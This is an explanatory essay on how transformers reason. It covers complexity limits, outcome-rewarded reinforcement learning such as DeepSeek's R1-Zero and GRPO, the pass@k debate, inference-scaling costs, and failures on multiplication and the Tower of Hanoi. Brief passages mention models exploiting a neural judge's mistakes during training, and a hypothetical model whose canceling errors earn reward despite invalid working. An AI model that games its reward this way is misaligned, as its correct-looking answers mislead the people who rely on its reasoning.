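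A real model's context has room for only a limited number of steps. If the context holds a million tokens, and the model uses one token for each swap and five for each arrangement, it runs out of room after about 166,000 swaps. Precision is a lesser problem, since 20 bits are enough to number a million positions. Strictly speaking, a model with a finite context is a very large finite-state machine, but so is a laptop, and laptops can do mathematics. A laptop can move data to an external disk when its memory is full, and a harness can do something similar for a model by copying the latest arrangement into a fresh context.

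Turing-completeness is also a low bar. Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a few simple rules, is Turing-complete, but it would be a poor choice for learning arithmetic from examples. A useful reasoner needs weights that let it solve the problem, and training has to be able to find them.

### Can training find the steps?

Li and colleagues made training easy by showing their models the correct arrangement after every swap. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards gives a model much less guidance, because the automatic check usually covers only the final answer. A model may reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, or a wrong answer after ninety-nine good steps and one mistake, and the reward doesn't distinguish the good steps from the bad ones.

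*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) studies this with a task similar to the cup puzzle. The model receives the links of two separate chains in scrambled order, together with a starting point, and has to name the last point on the same chain. Following a cup has the same form, since each swap links the cup's old place to its new one. The paper's proof that no fixed stack of layers can solve the task in one pass uses the five-cup problem, so it also assumes that TC0 and NC1 differ.

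A one-layer transformer can solve the task by writing down one point after another until it reaches the end of a chain. It can also earn nearly full reward by wandering back and forth along the correct chain until it gets there. Ran-Milo and colleagues proved that training on final answers alone leads to the direct method if enough training examples start close to the end of a chain. The model can then also solve harder examples than any it was trained on. Without such easy examples, learning becomes infeasible as the chains get longer, and even after exponentially long training the model behaves almost exactly as it did at the start.

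The proof covers a model that has a single layer with simplified attention and can write only points on the chains. Commercial reasoning models are far more complex. Ran-Milo and colleagues report that their experiments with language models based on Alibaba's Qwen agree with the theory on mathematical problems.

Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, offer a more general account. They treat reasoning as a series of choices among skills that the model already has. For each skill at each step they define a task-advantage ratio:

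ρ = P(final answer correct | the model uses this skill here) / P(final answer correct | it does not)

On average, training makes the model use the skill more often if ρ is above one and less often if ρ is below one.

The cups show how quickly this signal can fade. Suppose that a model carries out each swap correctly with probability p, and that after any mistake it gets the final arrangement right only by luck, one time in 120. For a correct swap, the ratio is then

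ρ = 1 + 119pⁿ⁻¹

If p is 0.5, the ratio is about 31 for a list of three swaps, 1.23 for ten and 1.0002 for twenty. With twenty swaps, the reward gives almost no information about whether any particular swap was right, which helps explain why easy examples matter so much. A better starting model also makes a large difference. If p is 0.9, the ratio for twenty swaps is still about 17.

Barzilai and colleagues proved that when the correct steps have a clear advantage, training finds them in a number of rounds that grows with the square of the chain's length. The number of rounds understates the work, because in their setting the model retries each problem until it succeeds, and only the successes count towards a round. Without this advantage, training can take exponentially long.

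It can also settle on the wrong steps, even for very simple problems, if the starting model is poor. Suppose a model habitually swaps the last two cups by mistake at the end of one step and again at the start of the next. The errors cancel, so the answer is right. If the model corrected only the first error, the second would make the answer wrong, so the reward discourages the correction. The model would then give right answers with invalid working, as Kambhampati and colleagues saw in their maze experiments, although those models learned in a different way.

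Both analyses start from a model with some competence. Ran-Milo and colleagues describe training as amplifying a minimal ability the model already has, while Barzilai and colleagues assume that the model has the individual skills and lacks only the ability to combine them. Neither shows that rewarding correct answers could teach a model a kind of step it never takes.

### How mistakes spread

Even a well-trained model makes some mistakes, and in a long chain of thought they can carry over into later steps. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought*, compare this drawback with the benefits of the chain. One of their examples is 7 × 26, which a chain can break into 7 × 2 = 14, 10 × 14 = 140, 7 × 6 = 42 and 140 + 42 = 182. A model trained only on single-digit products, multiplication by ten and addition can solve the problem this way, although it has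 never seen a product of this size, because each step is of a kind it was trained on.

But if the model writes 7 × 2 = 15, it goes on to 150 and ends with 192. It may do every later step correctly and still give a wrong answer, because it is answering a different question. Zhang and colleagues prove that the average error is at most the sum of two parts. The oracle-trajectory risk is the error the model would make on the last question if every earlier step had been correct. The trajectory-mismatch risk is the additional error that results when the model's own mistakes change the last question.

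In the multiplication, an error of 1 became an error of 10 when the model multiplied by ten. A simplified formula shows what this can do over a long chain. If each step adds a new error ε and multiplies the earlier error by a, the total after K steps is

ε(1 + a + a² + … + aᴷ⁻¹)

With ε = 0.01 and 100 steps, the total is about 0.02 if a is 0.5, exactly 1 if a is 1, and about 1,400 if a is 1.1. Zhang and colleagues derive the same three patterns for more general chains: errors stay bounded, grow linearly or grow exponentially. They also prove that some such stability is necessary. Without it, the mismatch can be arbitrarily large even if the model is close to the truth on every question and would answer the last one perfectly if the earlier steps were correct.

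For the cups, a = 1, because a wrong swap misplaces a few cups and later correct swaps move them around without changing how many are misplaced. Steps that catch and repair earlier mistakes would bring a below 1.

### What a different architecture could change

A transformer that is allowed to write enough steps can solve every problem in P, which includes every problem that another design could solve in polynomial time on an ordinary computer. So the fixed number of layers is not, by itself, a reason to think that transformers can't deliberate. A new architecture could still solve the same problems in fewer steps or be easier to train.

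Some problems may be too hard for any architecture. The blog post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Nobody knows a method much faster than trying every group of 300. Whether a fast method exists is the P versus NP question, which was still open on 3 December. If the answer is no, other architectures will need approximations and lucky guesses for such problems as much as transformers do.

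The alternatives differ more in the resources they need. Merrill and Sabharwal acknowledge that running a large transformer a polynomial number of times is probably impractical. Some recurrent networks can follow the cups as they read the list, without writing anything, and a looped transformer could do the merging by repeating its layers about log n times.

But these designs give up some parallelism in return. In 2022 Merrill and Sabharwal speculated that any architecture as parallel as the transformer would have similar limits, and parallel processing makes training on huge amounts of text affordable. Designers can put the serial work inside the network, which tends to make training slower, or leave it to the written steps, which makes answering slower. The theorems don't show which is more efficient for real problems. Experiments are also needed to find out whether rewards for correct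 answers will lead a large model to write good steps when the problem is less tidy than a row of cups.

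## How did training turn transformers into reasoning models?

In January 2025, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek published an experiment in which its researchers gave a large transformer difficult questions, rewarded it for correct final answers and left it to find its own intermediate steps. The model became far better at competition mathematics, although its architecture stayed the same. The method drew on ideas other researchers had been developing since 2022.

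### From prompts to rewards

In 2022, researchers at Google showed that a large language model solves more problems if its prompt includes a few examples with the steps written out. The model imitates the examples and writes out its own steps. A few months later, another group got much the same effect by adding "Let's think step by step" to the question. This technique, chain-of-thought prompting, changes neither the architecture nor the weights, so the models must already have had some ability to reason in steps, which a plain question didn't bring out.

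An obvious next step was to train models on worked solutions. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's account of its experiment, points out that people have to write these solutions and that a model that imitates them may never find a better method.

In 2022, Eric Zelikman and colleagues introduced STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner), a method in which a model produces most of its own training material. The model writes out working and an answer for each problem, and a program discards the attempts that end in a wrong answer. The researchers train the model on the remaining attempts, then repeat the process with the improved model. If the model fails a problem, they give it the correct answer as a hint, ask for working that leads to that answer, and train it on that working as if it had needed no hint. Without the hint, the model would learn nothing from problems it never solves, a difficulty that also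 affects later methods.

OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, in September 2024. According to *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), by Anson Ho and Arden Berg of the research group Epoch AI, OpenAI trained o1 on examples of reasoning and then improved its chain of thought with reinforcement learning. Ho and Berg estimated that GPT-4o, o1's likely predecessor, would have needed about nine times as much pre-training computation to match o1 on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. Across the three tests they studied, they put the gain from early reasoning models at around tenfold, and thought it plausibly larger than the gain from the transformer itself. The estimate is rough, and those tests suit reasoning models. But if it is roughly right, a change in training and use improved these scores more than the transformer architecture did.

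OpenAI did not publish o1's design, so outsiders couldn't rule out that a new architecture had contributed to its scores. DeepSeek's experiment is better evidence because its model's design was public.

### Rewarding only the answer

DeepSeek started with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a modified transformer that had been trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text. The model has 671 billion weights and uses 37 billion of them for each token. To make DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the researchers trained the base model using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, without first training it on worked solutions.

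DeepSeek gave the model a short instruction to write its reasoning first and then its answer, each inside its own pair of tags. A program checked math answers against the known ones and ran the model's code on a set of tests. The model received a reward for correct answers and one of equal weight for using the tags correctly, but no reward depended on what the reasoning contained. DeepSeek didn't use a neural network to judge the reasoning, because a model tends to exploit such a network's mistakes during long training.

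Each training step used 32 questions, with 16 attempts at each, and training lasted 10,400 steps. The researchers tracked progress on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong school students. R1-Zero's accuracy on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised it to 86.7%. Both final scores are well above the average human contestant's.

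The responses also grew steadily longer, eventually reaching thousands of tokens. After 8,200 training steps, the researchers doubled the maximum length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both accuracy and response length jumped. The model increasingly checked its work and tried alternative approaches. At one point, it suddenly began using the word "wait" much more often when it reconsidered a step.

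R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek therefore trained its main release, DeepSeek-R1, on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning before reinforcement learning, then did further rounds of both. R1 scored 79.8% on the same AIME, only about two points more than R1-Zero, so the examples improved its readability much more than its mathematics. *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning also increased the accuracy and response length of another base model, Qwen2.5-32B.

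These results fit the prediction of people who thought System 2 mainly needed more steps and suitable training. The obstacle they recognised in 2022 was that training didn't operate across several steps. This no longer applied with R1-Zero, because its reward covers the whole chain.

Reinforcement learning trains a reasoning model to get the whole answer right, rather than to match the next token of an existing text. The model keeps the same architecture and still writes one token at a time. The programmer who blogs as antirez objects to the idea that chain of thought turned language models into something new, because it is "still the same architecture with the same next token target", which is right about the architecture but not the target.

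### How the scoring works

DeepSeek used an algorithm called group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which judges each attempt by comparing it with the model's other attempts at the same question. If attempt i earns reward rᵢ, its score, called the advantage, is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the model makes eight attempts and two are right. If a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right attempt scores (1 − 0.25)/0.43, or about +1.73, and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes the tokens of the right attempts more likely and those of the wrong attempts less likely.

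A correct attempt scores about +2.65 if it is the only one of the eight that is right, and only about +0.38 if seven are right. The algorithm therefore concentrates on whatever distinguishes a rare success from the usual failures. But every token in an attempt gets the same score, so training can separate useful steps from useless ones only over many attempts.

Two safeguards keep the model from changing too fast. Let wᵢ be the probability of attempt i under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. In simplified form, training tries to maximise the average of

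min(wᵢAᵢ, clip(wᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · Aᵢ) − β · D

The clip function keeps wᵢ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. If ε = 0.2, raising a successful attempt's probability by more than 20% brings no further benefit. D measures how far the model has moved from a reference copy, and β sets the size of the penalty for moving. DeepSeek replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps, so the model could still change a lot over the run.

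If all eight attempts are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every score is zero, so the model learns nothing from those attempts. A model that solves a problem 2% of the time will fail all eight attempts about 85% of the time. STaR's hints address this problem, which also explains why Ran-Milo and colleagues found that training on their chain task needs enough easy examples.

### Does training create ability or bring it out?

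This dependence on existing successes makes it unclear whether the model learns to solve new problems or only becomes more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. DeepSeek's researchers believe that their base model had substantial potential for complex reasoning before reinforcement learning began. Its training text included much mathematics and code, as well as some web pages containing answers that OpenAI's models had written.

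Researchers study this question with a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a model has a 2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt (p = 0.02), its pass@1 is 2%, but its chance of solving the problem at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) is 1 − 0.98²⁵⁶, or about 99.4%. Someone who tried the model only once would probably conclude that it couldn't solve the problem.

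Training can raise pass@1 and lower pass@256 at the same time. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 2% of the time, and training raises that rate to 50% on one and lowers it to 0.1% on the other. Average pass@1 rises from 2% to about 25%, which makes the model more useful, but average pass@256 falls from 99% to about 61%, so the model covers fewer problems.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. Trained models were ahead when they had only a few attempts, but their base models caught up and overtook them when both had tens or hundreds. In one experiment, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others:

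| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

On the 2024 AIME, a base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. Yue and colleagues also found, on only two problems, that the base model was about as likely to write the trained model's answers as its own most typical ones. The trained model solved fewer problems partly because training makes a model's answers less varied, but it still fell behind when the researchers raised its randomness to match the base model's.

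With 256 attempts, a model could reach some correct answers by guessing, so Yue and colleagues read the working for the 25 hardest school mathematics problems that the base model had solved. They found at least one valid solution for 24 of them. The results were similar for programming, where guessing is less likely to succeed because the code has to pass a set of tests.

Luck may still play some part on the hardest problems. In one AIME solution that Yue and colleagues print as correct, the base model works on a problem about the possessions of a town's 900 residents. It gets a negative number of people, rejects this as impossible and starts again, which is good evidence that base models can check their own work. But in the final calculation it uses 1,924 for a sum that is actually 2,024, then subtracts 805 instead of 905, and it reaches the right answer, 73, only because the two errors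 cancel.

*ProRL* (short for "prolonged reinforcement learning"), a 2025 paper from NVIDIA, disputes the conclusion of Yue and colleagues. It reports that longer training let a model solve some problems that the starting model had failed on every attempt. The length of training may well matter. The 450 steps in the table are far fewer than R1-Zero's 10,400, although R1-Zero is a much larger model and the two runs differed in other ways too.

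### The experiments of 2026

The newest experiments partly support both sides. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong when it always chose the most likely next token, but got right after reinforcement learning. The original model solved all 29 within 64 attempts, and its average success rate on a single attempt was 23.5%. Much of the benefit of short training came from better formatting. Longer training also improved the reasoning itself, though modestly.

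*Select and Improve* (2026) used artificial arithmetic problems to control what a model knew before reinforcement learning. Some problems suit working forwards and others suit working backwards. The experimenters taught one model to work forwards, a second to work backwards, and a third to do either. At first, the third model picked a direction at random, so it was often wrong. Reinforcement learning taught it to match the direction to the problem. The other two improved on problems that suited their direction, including some longer ones, but made essentially no progress on the other kind. This suggests that reinforcement learning can help a model choose between strategies it already has and use them better, but doesn't teach it new ones.

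Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to help models solve questions on which every attempt fails. They first gave each model 256 attempts at every training problem to find those it could barely solve and those it couldn't solve at all. Next, they chose ten problems that the model had needed slightly more than 32 attempts to solve and ten that were slightly too hard for it to solve in 256, and trained it on a teacher's worked solutions to these. They then trained the model with ordinary GRPO, and repeated the whole cycle three times.

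This raised average pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points across five models and three mathematics tests, whereas GRPO alone lowered it by 0.5. Before training, the models left 538 problems unsolved after 256 attempts, counting a problem once for each model that failed it. The trained models solved 226 of these but failed 38 that they could solve before, leaving 350 unsolved.

The gain is real, but the new solutions came from a teacher, so it doesn't show that reward alone can produce them. The results for GRPO alone are perhaps more informative. Their average of −0.5 combines large changes in both directions. GRPO alone raised Qwen3-8B's pass@256 on the 2025 AIME from 12.2% to 36.7%, but lowered a Llama model's on the 2024 AIME from 53.3% to 36.7%. In these results, training sometimes extended a model's range, but not reliably.

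The two positions are also closer than they sound. Suppose a solution takes 20 steps and a base model gets each one right half the time. It will solve the whole problem about once in a million attempts, so pass@256 is practically zero. If training on easier problems raises the reliability of each step to 99%, the model will solve the problem 82% of the time. By the usual measure, training has created a new ability, even though the model could already take every step. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that with an astronomically large number of attempts, even randomly chosen tokens would include the right solution, so whether an ability was "already in the base model" depends on how many attempts are allowed.

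A model that finds a solution once in a million attempts can't, for practical purposes, solve the problem. Similarly, a person who can recall each rule of algebra but never finishes a proof can't yet do proofs. If she learns to do them by practicing, we would normally say that practice gave her the ability. But the evidence that reward alone can teach a model a kind of step it never took before is still weak.

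### How much comes from longer answers?

A reasoning model has had more training than its base model and also writes much more before it answers. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025), Toby Ord tried to separate the effects of these two differences. He compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first reasoning model, with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which he assumed was its base.

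Ord plotted the reasoning model's score against the number of tokens it wrote, using a logarithmic scale for the tokens. The points lay close to a straight line. He extended the line back to the length of the older model's answers to estimate the reasoning model's score at that length. He attributed the difference between that score and the older model's to training, and the rest of the gain to longer answers.

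| Test | Gain at the same length | Further gain from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (school competition problems) | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (harder competition problems) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

On the MATH problems, the longest answers had up to 30 times as many tokens. The gain works out to about 19 points for each tenfold increase in length.

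Ho and Berg had earlier attributed the gain between the same two models about equally to training and longer thinking. They measured the gain in equivalent training computation rather than in points, and credited training with everything the reasoning model gained when its extended thinking was off. But Epoch AI notes that even with extended thinking off, the reasoning model's answers were two to three times as long as the older model's. Ord's method corrects for this difference.

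Ord's split of the gain between training and length depends on which he adds first. He adds training at a fixed length, then adds length. To reverse the order, he would need to know how well the older model would do if it wrote 30 times as much, and his data don't include that. If it rambled or repeated itself, most of the gain would depend on having both training and length. Ord says that training taught the model to use longer chains productively, so his figures don't mean that 82% of the gain would have been available without training.

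A commenter on *How well does RL scale?*, a second essay by Ord, similarly argued that extra thinking eventually stops helping a given model, and that reinforcement learning raises the level at which this happens. Ord agreed that training makes longer reasoning useful, and said that most of the benefit of training comes from this longer reasoning. He is concerned about the cost, because developers pay for training once but pay for longer answers every time someone uses the model.

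Longer responses aren't always more accurate. *To Think or Not to Think* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that length mattered mainly for problems that a Qwen3 model solved between a quarter and three quarters of the time. On those problems, responses about as long as a typical correct one were the most accurate. On the hardest problems, longer responses did almost no better. When the researchers rewarded length directly, the models wrote more, but later in training the extra text often repeated itself. R1-Zero's responses grew without such a reward because longer ones were more often right.

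### Is the cost a lasting limit?

Ord's paper *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* estimates that training computation has to grow 10,000-fold to produce the same gain as 100 times more computation while answering. The estimate is based mainly on OpenAI's charts for o1, in which 100 times more thinking raised AIME accuracy from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times more reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. If the estimate is right, reinforcement learning will soon become too expensive to scale up much further, and most later gains will need longer answers.

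Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees that training and longer answers mostly work together, but considers the 10,000-fold figure uncertain because OpenAI's charts had few points and no numbers on their horizontal axes. Newer training algorithms may also do better. In one study at a much smaller scale, an improved method had more than twice the slope of GRPO. Epoch AI adds that the cost of reaching a given level of ability has been falling about five- to tenfold a year. On a set of very hard mathematics problems, one model needed about 43 million tokens to reach 27% accuracy in April 2025, and a newer one needed about 5 million that December.

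Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues that a model may use more tokens simply because its tasks are larger. A program that would take a person a week to write needs more text than one that would take an hour, however skilled the programmer is. The essay proposes comparing a model's cost with the cost of paying a person to do the same task. If the ratio stays the same as tasks get longer, the model is doing more work without becoming less efficient. The author suspects that this was the main pattern in 2025, but the essay's graphs use invented, illustrative data, so it doesn't establish how much of the progress fit that pattern.

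Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that reasoning models brought a one-off jump in scores, followed by progress two to three times as fast as that of other models. But developers increased reinforcement learning, computation while answering and the use of reasoning tokens within the same few months, so trends across models can't separate their effects.

### What this implies about architecture

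Whether reinforcement learning creates reasoning ability or mostly brings out existing ability matters less for the question of architecture than one might expect. If it mostly brings out existing ability, then the transformer had already learned from predicting text the steps of many solutions and, occasionally, how to put them in order. This weakens the view that the architecture lacked something essential to deliberation. If reinforcement learning creates the ability, then the same architecture could learn more than pre-training had taught it.

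Yue and colleagues provide evidence that the limit on what reinforcement learning adds is not a limit of the network. They tested a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1's reasoning, a process called distillation. It beat the original model at every number of attempts, including the large numbers at which models trained by reinforcement learning fell behind the original. The network was evidently capable of more than it had found through its own trial and error. Yue and colleagues therefore recommend better exploration, more training and longer interaction with an environment, none of which requires a new architecture.

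The gains from longer answers strengthen the case for a new architecture. Epoch AI observes that reinforcement learning doesn't seem to fit more reasoning steps into a single forward pass. The additional serial work happens in the written tokens, as expected from the theory of fixed-depth networks. If each further improvement requires several times as many tokens, a network that did more of this work internally might reach the same accuracy with less computation. Ord's data can't test this, because both of his models write out their steps.

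The benefits were also uneven. Ho and Berg found essentially no improvement on about a tenth of the tests they compared, and reasoning models gained little at writing fiction or at guessing where someone took a photograph. *DeepSeek-R1* notes that writing has no reliable automatic check, and so no dependable reward to train on. A different architecture trained in the same way would have the same problem.

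## Did the reasoning failures blamed on the transformer persist?

Reinforcement learning made transformers much better at competition mathematics, but they still failed at some far simpler tasks. Between 2023 and early 2026, several research groups presented such failures as signs of a limit in the architecture. Newer models have since solved problems much harder than those tasks, though they still make mistakes in long, exact calculations when they can't run code.

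### Multiplication and logic puzzles

In 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly only 59% of the time. In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) asked whether such errors were incidental or pointed to a deeper limit. They tested GPT-4 and two older models on three tasks. The first was multiplying numbers of up to five digits. The second was Einstein's puzzle, in which the solver works out from clues who lives in which house and owns which pet. The third was picking numbers from a list to get the highest possible total, without picking any two that are next to each other in the list.

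They drew each problem as a graph linking each intermediate result to the earlier ones it depends on. For 7 × 49, the graph includes 7 × 9 = 63, the carried 6, 7 × 4 = 28 and 28 + 6 = 34. Writing the 3 from 63 after 34 gives 343. The graph let them count the steps a problem needed and find the step where a model went wrong.

Accuracy fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero as the problems grew. After extra training on about 1.8 million multiplication problems, GPT-3 was almost perfect at the sizes covered by that training but failed on larger ones. The same thing happened when the training examples showed all the working, and after two much longer training runs, which cost $50,000 and $40,000.

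Dziri and colleagues concluded that the models were matching pieces of a new problem to pieces of their training data. The computations behind correct answers did appear more often in that data than those behind wrong ones. When a model multiplied four-digit by two-digit numbers, a size missing from its training examples, 82.3% of its correct answers had at least one mistake in the working.

They also gave a mathematical argument that such models must fail on long problems. Suppose that a model spoils a correct calculation with probability ε at each step, and gets a spoiled one back on track with probability at most c. The calculation can be right after step n because it stayed right or because it recovered, so the probability sₙ that it is right satisfies

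sₙ ≤ (1 − ε) · sₙ₋₁ + c · (1 − sₙ₋₁)

In the long run, sₙ can't stay above c / (c + ε). Dziri and colleagues assume that a model recovers only by luck, which makes c tiny. If ε is 1% and c is 0.01%, this upper limit is about 1%.

But the transformer architecture doesn't require c to be so low. If a model has a one-in-five chance at each step of correcting a calculation that has gone wrong, the limit rises to 95%, and DeepSeek's R1-Zero learned during training to recheck its steps. Dziri and colleagues also note that their argument applies to any system that performs each step well but imperfectly. That includes recurrent networks and people working by hand, so the argument gives no reason to prefer another architecture.

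Later work traced the trouble with multiplication to more specific causes. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) examined a transformer that had learned to multiply without writing out its steps, through training that started with written steps and gradually removed them. The transformer had learned the links between distant digits that multiplication needs. The network can represent these links, but standard training doesn't encourage it to learn them.

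Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, retested multiplication and the list problem on three reasoning models: DeepSeek-R1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Accuracy still fell as the problems got longer. Their explanation is that attention gives a little weight to the wrong tokens, and that these small errors add up until they cross a threshold and the model writes a wrong token. In one simple case, their formula becomes

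accuracy = 1 − exp(−1 / (r n²))

where n is the length of the task and r is a noise rate. If r is 0.0001, accuracy is 98% at length 50, 63% at 100, 22% at 200 and 6% at 400. On a graph this looks like a sudden collapse of reasoning, but the model's method is the same throughout.

The formula fitted most of the results from eight tasks and about 200,000 prompts. It failed for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, and fitted only after Raju and Netrapalli made the model follow a fixed method. A formula with two adjustable numbers can fit many patterns, so their experiment with prompts is more persuasive. When they had Gemini 2.5 Flash label every digit with its place value, which makes the right digit easier to find, it multiplied more accurately than the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did with a plain prompt. This suggests that the models could carry out multiplication but often used the wrong digits.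 However, the attention mechanism that locates those digits is part of the architecture, and the researchers think that design changes might reduce its noise.

### The Tower of Hanoi and the impossible river crossings

The best-known claim of a reasoning limit came from Apple in June 2025. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) used puzzles whose difficulty they could raise gradually, and programs to check every move. In one puzzle, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. N disks require at least 2ᴺ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

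"The Illusion of Thinking" compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's models with and without reasoning, using 25 attempts at each puzzle size. On easy puzzles, the versions without reasoning did as well or better and wrote less. Reasoning helped on puzzles of medium difficulty, and on hard ones both versions scored zero. In the Tower of Hanoi, reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks. Near the point of failure they also started to write less, although they were well below their output limit. Giving them the solution method in the prompt made almost no difference.

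Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied the same month with three main objections. First, Apple had marked models wrong for failing to solve versions of a river-crossing puzzle that have no solution. In this puzzle, actors and their agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own is present, which is impossible with six or more pairs and a boat for three. Second, each move in the disk puzzle takes about ten tokens, so a 64,000-token answer has room for only 12 or 13 disks. Some models wrote that they were stopping to keep the answer short. Third, when Lawsen asked several models for a program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, they nearly always wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens, though he ran few trials.

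Lawsen was right that some of the river crossings were impossible. In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped those cases, along with the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. They reported that models still mostly failed the river crossing with three pairs, which takes 11 moves.

The objection about length is weaker. A solution for eight disks needs only about 2,550 tokens, and Lawsen acknowledges that the failures begin well below the token limit. He suggests that models stop early because they misjudge how much they can write, but that doesn't explain illegal moves, the first of which typically came around move 40 with eight disks. Lawsen's programs show that models know the procedure, which is in many textbooks, but not that they can carry it out move by move.

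Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, avoided long answers by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time. The model still began to fail at around eight disks. When two copies of it took turns, they did worse and often moved disks back and forth endlessly. A puzzle's length is evidently a poor guide to its difficulty. On the river crossings, the model solved cases with 100 pairs and a boat for four, while the hardest cases had just four or five pairs and a boat for three, which leaves very few valid routes.

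Part of the collapse at eight disks may occur because each extra disk doubles the number of moves. A model that gets 99.73% of moves right, with independent errors, would solve eight disks half the time, nine disks a quarter of the time and ten disks 6% of the time. But a constant error rate can't explain everything Shojaee and colleagues saw. Claude made its first mistake after move 100 with ten disks, but before move 50 with 12.

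Newer models still collapse as puzzles get harder, but at a higher level of difficulty. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on nine kinds of puzzle at increasing levels of difficulty and found a point of collapse for every model. OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro reached the fifth or sixth level on most kinds, with Gemini 3 Pro close behind. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the models Apple had tested, typically failed between the first and third levels on the more demanding kinds.

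### Knowing a procedure and carrying it out

*Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (Koplow, Galanti and Poggio, 2026) separated these two abilities more cleanly. Its models had to reconstruct a hidden rule that turns a row of bits into a 0 or a 1. The rule has many terms, and each equals 1 only if three particular bits are all 1. Each example switches on some of the terms, and the rule gives 1 if an odd number of those terms equal 1. Given the terms found so far and 32 examples, a model had to identify the three bits in the next term. A random guess would be right one time in 220.

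They tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, with and without the ability to run code:

| Terms already known | GPT-5.6 Sol alone | GPT-5.6 Sol with code | Opus 4.8 alone | Opus 4.8 with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 3 of 100 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 44 of 46 | 0 of 100 | 49 of 50 |

Koplow and colleagues describe the failures as a collapse of reasoning on unfamiliar problems. But going from 15 terms to 255 mostly adds routine work. With 255 known terms, a solver who uses all 32 examples has to evaluate about 4,000 terms, and a single slip can turn a 0 into a 1. The models succeeded once a computer did this work, so they must have identified the right calculation.

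A further experiment supports this reading. After two smaller Qwen models had each solved a step by writing and running a program, the researchers told them they could no longer run code and gave them examples for the next step. Both got under 1% right, even with the program in context and three chances to revise. A transformer can in theory execute such a program by writing out every step, but these models couldn't do so accurately enough.

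### Failures called intrinsic to the architecture

*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) reviews hundreds of studies and classes some failures as "fundamental", meaning usually intrinsic to the architecture. These include mistakes in counting and arithmetic, failure to combine two known facts, and the reversal curse, in which a model trained on "A is B" can't infer "B is A".

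Researchers' explanations for these failures often point to causes other than the architecture. They attribute the reversal curse to training models to predict text in one direction only. BERT, an older transformer that reads text in both directions, doesn't have this problem, and adding reversed sentences to the training data reduces it in other models. Writing out the steps helps models combine facts, as the theory of single passes predicts. For counting, the suspected causes include how software splits text into tokens, how the network represents position, and the training data. Of these, only the representation of position is clearly part of the architecture.

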